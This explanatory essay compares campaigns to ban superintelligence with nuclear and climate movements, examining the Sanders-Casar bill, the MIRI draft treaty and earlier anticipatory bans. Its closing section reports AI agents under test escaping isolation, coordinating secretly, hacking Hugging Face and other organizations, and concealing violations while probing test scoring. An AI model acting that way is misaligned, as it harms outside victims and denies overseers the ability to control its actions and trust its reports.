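# How campaigns to ban advanced AI differ from nuclear and climate campaigns

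## What the three movements asked for

Campaigns to ban advanced AI call on governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. The campaigns grew out of open letters that AI researchers signed in 2023. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill in the United States Congress that would make developing superintelligence a crime. Both supporters and critics of a ban cite older movements in their arguments, chiefly those against nuclear weapons and fossil fuels. Sanders told the Associated Press that Washington could reach a deal with China on AI much as Ronald Reagan had worked out a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times).

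The nuclear, climate and AI campaigns have all made maximal demands. A maximal demand calls for a complete end to a weapon, fuel or technology when governments offer at most limits. People who cite the older campaigns usually want to infer either that such a demand influenced governments once and could do so again, or that it failed once and will fail again. A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that breaks this kind of inference. AI and nuclear weapons differ in many ways, but only some of those differences are disanalogies. Identifying them requires knowing what each movement wanted, because the demands were less alike than the slogans.

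### Nuclear weapons: a freeze, then abolition

The American freeze campaign began in 1980 with the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race," a short document by Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher who had worked at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. She wrote it at the urging of US peace groups. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement that allowed verification, meaning that each side could check the other's compliance. Forsberg pointed out that the two countries already held more than 50,000 nuclear weapons and planned to build 20,000 more. A freeze would not have reduced the existing stockpiles, but she argued that a halt at rough parity favored neither side and would open the way to deep cuts or elimination later.

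The freeze proposal was simple enough to put to a vote. Voters in 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts passed a freeze resolution in November 1980, and 88 percent of 180 Vermont town meetings backed one in March 1982. On June 12, about a million people rallied in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament, the largest peace rally the country had seen. That fall the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the US electorate. It lost in one state and three localities. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils, 71 county councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had endorsed the freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but the Republican Senate blocked it.

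The freeze counts as a maximal demand because it would have ended all new weapons at once, while the Reagan administration was expanding the arsenal and offered only negotiations. It was still more moderate than the demands of several European movements of the same years, which wanted their own side to disarm unilaterally. The condition that the freeze be mutual was important, because critics said that a halt would lock in a Soviet lead, and polls found that most Americans supported a freeze but not one that preserved a Soviet advantage.

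Abolition became a prominent demand later. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007 as a coalition of activist groups, worked with sympathetic governments on a treaty to ban all nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, test, produce, possess or threaten to use them. It entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

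### Climate: a temperature and a fuel

Climate campaigners' central demand was a numerical limit on warming. Small island states pushed for 1.5 °C above preindustrial levels. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments made a firmer commitment to stay well below 2 °C and promised to "pursue efforts" toward 1.5 °C. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, found that meeting the lower limit would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. Part of the movement goes further and asks for an end to coal, oil and gas. One coalition promotes a fossil fuel non-proliferation treaty, named after the 1968 nuclear treaty, under which countries would stop opening new extraction projects and wind down existing ones. At the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, governments agreed to transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems but set no date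 for ending their use.

### AI: a prohibition in advance

The best-known text of the AI campaigns is the Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning. The following month, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published a draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. It proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the training of large models and require monitoring of AI chips.

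ControlAI, a London-based campaign group that wants superintelligence prohibited, lobbies individual legislators. By December 2025, more than a hundred British parliamentarians had backed a statement calling for a weaker measure, binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The Statement, the MIRI team and ControlAI all ultimately call for an anticipatory ban, a prohibition agreed before anyone has built or used what it forbids.

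Sanders and Casar have put the demand into a proposed law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on September 3, 2026. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23 and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The two bills contain both a ban and a pause.

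The permanent ban would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute artificial superintelligence, as Tom's Guide explained in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The House text covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from three weeks earlier, words the definition differently. Casar drew attention to a second tier of the ban, which covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions, Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

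The pause would apply to systems above a threshold of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the head of the new department would adjust it every year. Until that department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one not yet released. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the pause would affect the kind of product companies already sell, unlike the ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built.

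A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would run all this. Companies would submit plans to it before development and need its approval before public deployment. It could order a dangerous system removed from the internet, modified or disabled. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could be barred from the industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit assets. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the corporate sanction a "corporate death penalty" and likened the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements, and to use tools such as export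 controls, to prevent superintelligence from being built abroad.

The US government's position is far from the ban that campaigners want. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard. He also told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Both versions remain in committee. Before the November 2026 midterms, the Associated Press gave the bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, has since urged her party to put a pause, regulation and the ban at the top of its agenda on "day 1." Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its two-year term ends, and Sanders intends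 to revive his when the new Congress convenes in January, TechRadar reported in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. A Democratic majority would help him get hearings and perhaps a vote, but it would not be enough to override a veto by Trump, which takes two-thirds of each chamber.

### Ban, pause and pacing

The demands look most different when one asks what would have to happen before the forbidden activity could start again.

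| Demand | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze (1980) | Testing, production and deployment by both superpowers | No date; cuts were to follow |
| Nuclear prohibition treaty (2017) | All development, production and possession by members | Never |
| Fossil fuel treaty proposal | New extraction, then existing extraction | Never |
| Superintelligence Statement (2025) | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus and strong public support |
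| Sanders-Casar ban (2026) | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | Never, unless Congress repeals it |
| Sanders-Casar pause (2026) | Training and release above 10²⁵ operations | Once the department has its staff and rules |

A ban forbids development indefinitely. A pause stops it until a set date or until a condition is met, and pacing slows it without stopping it. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. In March 2026, Sanders proposed a conditional pause in a bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. The Superintelligence Statement falls between a ban and a pause. It calls for a prohibition with no end date but names conditions for lifting it, so a government that thought the conditions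 achievable could treat it as a long pause.

Pacing is closer to what the industry has suggested. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has described raising limits on intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve. Sanders rejects this approach, saying in the September 23 release, "You don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes." Orlando Advocate reposted the release as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

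The nuclear demands fit these categories only roughly. The freeze resembles an AI pause, since both stop further growth and leave what exists in place. The 2017 treaty is permanent, like a ban, but states that joined it with weapons would have to dismantle them. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so a ban on it would require no dismantling. Someone who cites the freeze in support of a permanent ban is therefore comparing an initial measure with a final goal.

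### How a maximal demand is supposed to work

Campaigners who ask for more than a government will grant usually plan in steps. A simple, total demand draws attention that a technical proposal would not. That attention turns into pressure once officials believe they will lose votes, or support they need for something else, if they ignore the issue. To relieve the pressure, they concede something smaller, such as a treaty, an agency or just a public promise. The campaign then builds its next demand on that concession. Forsberg included this last step in her text, where she presented the freeze as preparation for reductions.

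Each step can fail, and the AI campaigns have so far made some progress on the first two. Axios judged in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that even if the bill does not advance, it shows that Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive policy. It does not show how large that audience is. Nuclear freeze supporters could point to referendum results in nine states, but no state has yet held a referendum on superintelligence. The nearest AI equivalent is the roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centers in the 2026 midterms, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. Landes reports that those voters were mainly concerned about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

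Pressure on officials is harder to observe from outside. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later recalled that the administration took the freeze campaign "as a serious movement that could undermine congressional support" for its buildup. For AI campaigns, the evidence of such pressure is at most suggestive. The Associated Press observed that several possible 2028 presidential candidates rushed out AI proposals in September 2026. But they may have been responding to news that summer that AI agents at OpenAI had broken out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, rather than to any campaign.

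The third step depends on a smaller measure being available, and several are. Common Dreams reported that on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards agency would publish voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents. Given the shared date, the act was probably not a response to the ban, but legislators could pass a measure like it to show that they had acted. Congress could also concede part of the Sanders-Casar bill by creating the department and dropping the prohibition.

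An extreme demand could make such measures more likely through the radical flank effect. Sociologists use this term for the change, up or down, in support for moderate groups caused by a more radical group in the same movement. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary." If legislators now find Steinhauser easier to deal with, the effect is positive. It is negative when opponents use the radicals to discredit the moderates as well. The televangelist Jerry Falwell did this in 1983 with newspaper advertisements that attacked "freeze-niks" and "unilateral disarmers" together, although the freeze was a bilateral proposal.

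### When a precedent transfers

If a demand in the 1980s helped produce some result, we can expect a similar result from a similar demand today only if we know which feature of the earlier case made the difference and can find that feature in the new one. Other differences don't matter, however large they are. For example, uranium is radioactive and software is not, which matters a good deal to an inspector but hardly at all to a senator worried about a referendum.

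Forsberg could present a mutual halt as fair because the superpowers were roughly equal, a premise her critics attacked. Trump says that the United States leads China in AI "by a lot." If Americans believe him, a mutual halt should win support at home more easily than the freeze did, since it would preserve their lead. For the same reason, it should be harder to persuade Beijing to accept one. In that case the freeze is a poor guide, and the Baruch Plan of 1946 may be a better one. The plan would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

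That episode comes up repeatedly in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the most systematic survey of such comparisons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to make recommendations about AI, and sorted them into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Popular campaigns are not one of these areas, so the review is more relevant to the use of nuclear precedents in general than to the freeze.

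Many authors list the same differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is software and hard to detect, it changes fast, private companies rather than states lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. AI is also a general-purpose technology used across the economy, while nuclear weapons are a single class of military device. Both AI and nuclear technology are dual use, meaning they can serve permitted or dangerous purposes, but authors who study verification find this problem worse in AI.

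Hatz disagrees with critics who conclude from such lists that the analogy is useless, because most writers who use it do not need the two cases to be closely alike. Some rework concepts from nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," a standoff in which each power could sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. Others look for warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues trace the failure of the Baruch Plan to the Soviet view that it would cement American dominance. They contrast it with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in their account became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Still others use history to widen the range of options people will discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe found that serious officials considered giving an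 international authority control of atomic energy between 1944 and 1951, which makes it harder to dismiss a comparable proposal for AI as unthinkable.

Hatz is right that a precedent can suggest an idea without predicting whether it will succeed. But ban advocates and their critics are both making predictions, so her point is less useful for settling their arguments with each other. Even a warning depends on a causal claim. The Baruch Plan is evidence against an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead only if a locked-in lead caused the plan to fail, and Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tension, secrecy and domestic maneuvering. Hatz's sample also likely underrepresents people who think the comparison is worthless, because she selected works that use a nuclear case to make recommendations, and such people seldom write those.

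She also repeats a caution from the historians in her sample. Ord notes that history has no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that there was only one early nuclear age to learn from. The same caution applies to the freeze. There was only one such campaign, and Gorbachev, who already wanted nuclear disarmament, came to power in March 1985 as it was fading, so whatever followed had at least two possible causes.

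## Banning a technology before it exists

Nuclear disarmament campaigners never had to persuade anyone that the bomb was real. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the usual estimate is that about 140,000 people in Hiroshima had died by the end of that year. Later evidence showed that nuclear tests also exposed people far from any target to fallout. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. All 23 men aboard fell ill, and one died that September. From 1958 researchers in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

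Climate campaigners have had measurements to cite. Charles David Keeling began recording carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and the record has continued since. The UN's climate science body estimates that the decade to 2020 was on average 1.1 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century.

Campaigners against superintelligence cannot point to victims, photographs or a temperature record, as nuclear and climate campaigners can. They also lack an agreed definition of what they want to ban. Seismometers can detect nuclear tests and instruments can measure carbon dioxide, but competent engineers could disagree about whether a given system is superintelligent.

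Much of what the older movements feared also lay in the future, which makes the contrast less sharp. The freeze campaign wanted to prevent a nuclear war between the superpowers, which had never happened. In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about such a war, in which Kansas is attacked. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, three years before scientists on the UN panel concluded that the evidence pointed to a discernible human influence on the climate. Still, both movements could extrapolate from something people had seen, as viewers of *The Day After* could imagine the destruction of Hiroshima on a larger scale. To accept the case against superintelligence, people have to believe that a much more capable system would behave in ways no system has so far, with results that nobody could reverse.

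### Nothing to dismantle

Acting early has advantages too. When 122 states adopted the nuclear prohibition treaty in 2017, nine countries held roughly 15,000 warheads. Their war plans depended on those weapons, as did promises some of them had made to allies. Because no superintelligence exists yet, nobody would have to scrap one or rewrite a war plan that relied on one, and no company earns money from one.

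A ban in advance could also avoid the bargain at the center of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a weapon before 1967. The five promise to negotiate toward disarmament, and the other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The other members have complained for decades that the five haven't kept their promise. A treaty on superintelligence would not have to divide its members this way, because none of them has a superintelligence.

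The MIRI draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), aims to halt progress even earlier, before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at human level across all cognitive domains and could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues concede that "bans are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies" but make an exception for this one because they consider it uniquely dangerous. Their draft would avoid inequality in who possesses the technology, but not in who controls the agreement. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement.

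Governments and companies can have a stake in the prospect of a technology that doesn't exist yet. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026, according to Roll Call. A government that believes this will see a ban as giving up a victory, especially if it thinks it is ahead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

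### Earlier bans in advance

Governments have banned weapons in advance, with mixed results. In 1899, four years before the Wright brothers flew, a peace conference at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. By the time the ban came up for renewal in 1907, airships and airplanes were flying, and Germany, France and Russia refused to sign. In 1911, an Italian pilot bombed Ottoman positions in Libya. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, has lasted much better. But the superpowers gave up little by agreeing to it, because both already had missiles that could reach the same targets from the ground.

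In both cases, states renounced something that seemed to be of little use at the time. The promise held in space, where this remained true, but lapsed in the air, where what they had renounced became useful. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a bad sign for a ban on superintelligence, which its developers expect to be enormously valuable.

Leo Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret is closer to the AI case in another respect, since he was trying to restrain scientists rather than armies. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. He patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, the feasibility of a bomb depended largely on whether a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. In February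 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris suggesting that physicists might keep such results to themselves, and he persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi to hold back work done in New York. Joliot-Curie's team replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. In April they published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. Within days, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible new explosive.

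Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American journals began sending uranium papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. Szilard also persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement suggesting that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result from their own graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

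Szilard's push for secrecy is weak support for a ban. He wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, and by the summer of 1939 he was also trying to get President Roosevelt to back American research. Secrecy may have slowed a rival, but it did not stop the bomb from being built. The episode does show how fragile voluntary restraint is, since Szilard needed only a few laboratories to agree and one refusal was enough to defeat him in 1939.

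The best precedent for an anticipatory ban is probably the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which governments added to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Diplomats first discussed such lasers in the 1970s as one of several future weapons, but the subject got little attention compared with napalm, which was already injuring people. Sweden and Switzerland raised it again in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then held four expert meetings on the medical, technical and legal questions. By then the lasers were less hypothetical, since armies had used some versions in the field, and everyone was familiar with blindness. The United States, which had opposed a ban, eventually led the effort.

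The protocol was also narrow. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war. The United States and Britain wanted to cover only weapons designed to blind people permanently, and they prevailed. Armies could therefore keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. A ban on superintelligence would probably be hard to narrow in this way, because the general ability that would make such a system dangerous would also make it useful.

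### Why a borrowed strategy fitted badly

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, is the closest modern case. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and governments began discussing the issue under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons a year later. By 2020 the coalition had 160 organizations in 66 countries, but only 30 of the convention's member states supported a ban.

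Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, published a study that year of what was going wrong with the campaign. They compared it with the successful campaigns against blinding lasers and antipersonnel landmines, looking at how each framed its issue, how it recruited and pressured people, and which institution it worked through. The recruiting and lobbying were similar in all three and seemed to help. Rosert and Sauer attributed the trouble to the framing and the choice of institution, which the campaign had copied from its predecessors.

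Landmines and blinding lasers are recognizable objects that cause recognizable injuries. Campaigners against mines could show photographs of people who had lost limbs and publish data from field hospitals. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, often without visibly changing it, and it leaves no characteristic wound. The phrase "killer robots" got attention but made the subject sound like science fiction, which helped opponents say that the weapons did not exist yet. The campaign against autonomous weapons also borrowed the argument that the weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians, an objection that better technology might one day answer.

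Negotiations under the convention require consensus, so a few states can block a treaty. The landmine campaign got around this by moving to separate talks led by Canada. In 2020 the autonomous weapons campaign had no comparable state to lead it and too few supporters. Rosert and Sauer recommended arguing from human dignity, asking for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons, and pressing for majority votes within the convention.

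Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that three cases cannot show which of these factors mattered most. But almost every mismatch they identified also applies to superintelligence, which has no victims, has no outward appearance, and sounds like fiction to many people. Their advice would lead toward requiring human control and official approval of advanced systems, which is closer to the licensing part of the Sanders-Casar bill than to its ban.

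Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons has grown. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that called for further talks, and campaigners now count more than 120 governments in favor of binding rules. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave their expert group until 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement, in time for a review conference that November, but they did not settle whether the agreement would be binding. More than twelve years of talks have produced no treaty. Meanwhile, both sides in Ukraine have used drones that can finish an attack on their own after a pilot picks the target, so a campaign that began as an attempt to ban these weapons in advance is increasingly trying to restrict their use.

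### What would count as superintelligence

The problem that Rosert and Sauer found with autonomy is worse for intelligence, which comes in degrees and has no agreed unit. Sanders and Casar reworded their definition of artificial superintelligence within three weeks. Their September 3 summary covered any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks," as well as any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The bill they introduced on September 23 covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The accompanying press release, which Orlando Advocate reposted, also uses "exceeds" and "most domains."

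These edits make a large difference because existing products arguably already match people at a broad range of tasks. Leading models translate, write software, summarize contracts and answer exam questions at least as well as a typical adult. The clause about easy modification widens the reach further, because developers can often improve a finished model at particular tasks with a little extra training. A prosecutor could have used the summary's wording against products that millions of people use, which Sanders and Casar probably did not intend.

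The later wording sets a higher threshold, but how high depends on which humans and which tasks count. Today's best systems might outperform an average adult at most tasks that can be done in writing, but they would struggle more to outperform specialists on projects that last for months. Neither the summary nor the release names a comparison group, so a court or the new department might have to choose one.

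Both versions have a second test, for systems able to disempower humanity. The summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example, and the release mentions only overthrowing it. The narrower wording is safer, since a good hacking tool or propaganda generator might "undermine" a government. The test's more basic defect is that a ban on building something has to take effect before anyone builds it, and nobody can safely test whether even a finished system can overthrow a government. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem because they track ingredients they can weigh. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

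The bill's tier of precursor traits looks like an attempt to find such ingredients. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said the bill targets "recursive self-improvement," in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Investigators could at least look for this activity in a company's records. The capacity to deceive humans, another listed trait, is a poorer choice because researchers have already observed deception in many current models. Read literally, this tier would apply the ban to existing systems.

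Scher and colleagues deal with the problem by regulating the computation used in training, which can be measured. Their goal is to prevent superintelligence, which they define strictly as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold for a pause, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². They chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities. By their estimates, two models released in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times the 10²⁴ limit to train. The treaty would let people keep using such models but not train new ones on that scale.

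| Text | What it covers | Reach in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary by Sanders and Casar, September 3 | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Arguably several products on sale |
| Bill of September 23, as Stan describes it | AI that beats humans in most domains or tasks | Depends on which humans and tasks count |
| Precursor tier, as Roll Call describes it | AI able to deceive humans, modify itself or help design weapons of mass destruction | Many current models, on a literal reading |
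| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations | New models on the scale of leading 2025 systems |

Making a ban on a technology that doesn't exist yet enforceable means restricting something that already does. The rule then affects companies with products and customers, so much of the advantage of acting early disappears.

Trump told the UN that American government documents would now use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because, he said, "artificial" makes it sound fake. If agencies comply, the government will refer to AI in general by the same term that campaigners want the law to use for the technology it bans.

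### Jet engines in the 1920s

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the whole effort is premature. In 2023 he compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI with asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. In a May 2024 post on X, he imagined someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on controlling aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at close to the speed of sound. He argued that jet travel became very safe through decades of careful engineering and gradual improvement, which nobody could have done before the engine existed.

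LeCun was writing about safety research and control, but his argument applies to bans as well. Regulators in 1925 knew about propellers, wood and fabric, and any rule they wrote for fast aircraft would probably have restricted the wrong things. The same could happen with AI. Limits on training compute are based on the assumption that capability comes from large training runs, and Scher and colleagues admit that new development methods could make their treaty less effective. If LeCun is right that today's language models will not lead to human-level AI, a cap on training them could block useful products without reducing the real danger. A definition based on what a system can do avoids that mistake, but it would share the vagueness of the Sanders-Casar bill.

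In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell answered a similar comparison by Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, who had likened fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there, because the industry is trying to build the technology that skeptics call remote. Scher and colleagues similarly note that many AI labs state that they aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. The labs are also spending far more on this goal than anyone was spending on jet airliners in 1925.

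Russell also likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine" in a speech in September 1933. Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and thought of the chain reaction soon afterward. The story shows that an expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, though many predicted breakthroughs have not happened.

Another reply is that engineers made aviation safe by learning from crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people and left wreckage to study. The same approach would work for advanced AI if its failures were also limited and recoverable. Ban advocates dispute LeCun's view that they would be. The aircraft comparison can't settle this disagreement because it assumes LeCun is right.

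### The 2023 pause letter

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma behind these arguments. While a technology is young, society can still change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 favored acting early, despite the uncertainty about harm. It called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It also called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of Sanders's data center bill, quotes the letter's call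 for a pause.

More than 30,000 people signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading lab announced a pause and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The six months ended in September 2023, and over the following year several companies released models that matched or surpassed GPT-4, none of which caused a catastrophe.

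Critics can therefore treat the letter as a false alarm. That is not entirely fair, since the signatories had asked for time to develop safety rules and had not predicted a disaster by a certain date. But a campaign that calls something urgent loses credibility when no disaster follows, whatever its exact words were. A similar request succeeded in 1974, when a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied until the following year, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines. Those scientists were a small community, mostly dependent on public grants, with no products to sell, whereas the AI labs had competitors and paying customers.

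Damage to the movement's credibility is hard to find in the numbers. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed the Superintelligence Statement in late 2025, but signing takes little effort, and a signature count doesn't show whether legislators stopped listening. Some officials started listening in 2023. That October, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and in November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged at a British summit that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause may have helped, but ChatGPT had already put AI on every government's agenda, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

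Waiting also made a limit more disruptive. In March 2023, a limit at GPT-4's level would have stopped only a handful of companies from building more advanced models. The Sanders-Casar threshold is close to that level, but by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it, so a limit there would now affect a large industry. Because they lack political support, Scher and colleagues want a text ready for when leaders decide to act, so that negotiators don't have to start from nothing.

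### The Hugging Face break-in

Sanders believes the moment came in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Axios reported that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. It also reported that they wanted answers to complete their assignment, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

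After the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that its system had also accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. Sanders's office cited these incidents as the reason for the bill.

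The events of 2026 supply part of what the campaign lacked. Skeptics could previously dismiss AI systems escaping their developers' control as an idea from films, but there is now a dated event with a named victim and an outside investigation. The agents' concealment is especially relevant, because an AI that announced its intentions would be much easier to stop, and so is the delay in identifying them. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the company discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

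But the harm was a computer intrusion, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt. The agents were trying to get a test result rather than power over people, and they were not superintelligent. A legislator with no prior opinion who read the reports might reasonably conclude that companies need better isolation, outside inspectors and liability for damage, none of which requires a ban.

Arguing from the break-in to a ban requires two more claims: that much more capable systems would have the same fault, and that people could not then recover from it. Scher and colleagues had argued for both the year before. They pointed out that developers still cannot stop current models from lying or exploiting loopholes in their training, and they expected the hardest problems to appear only in systems too capable for people to correct. The break-in gives some support to the first claim, but no accident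 that people recover from can support the second. For now, the break-in is better evidence for the bill's temporary pause, which would apply to systems that companies are already developing, than for its permanent ban.

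## What a partly met demand achieves

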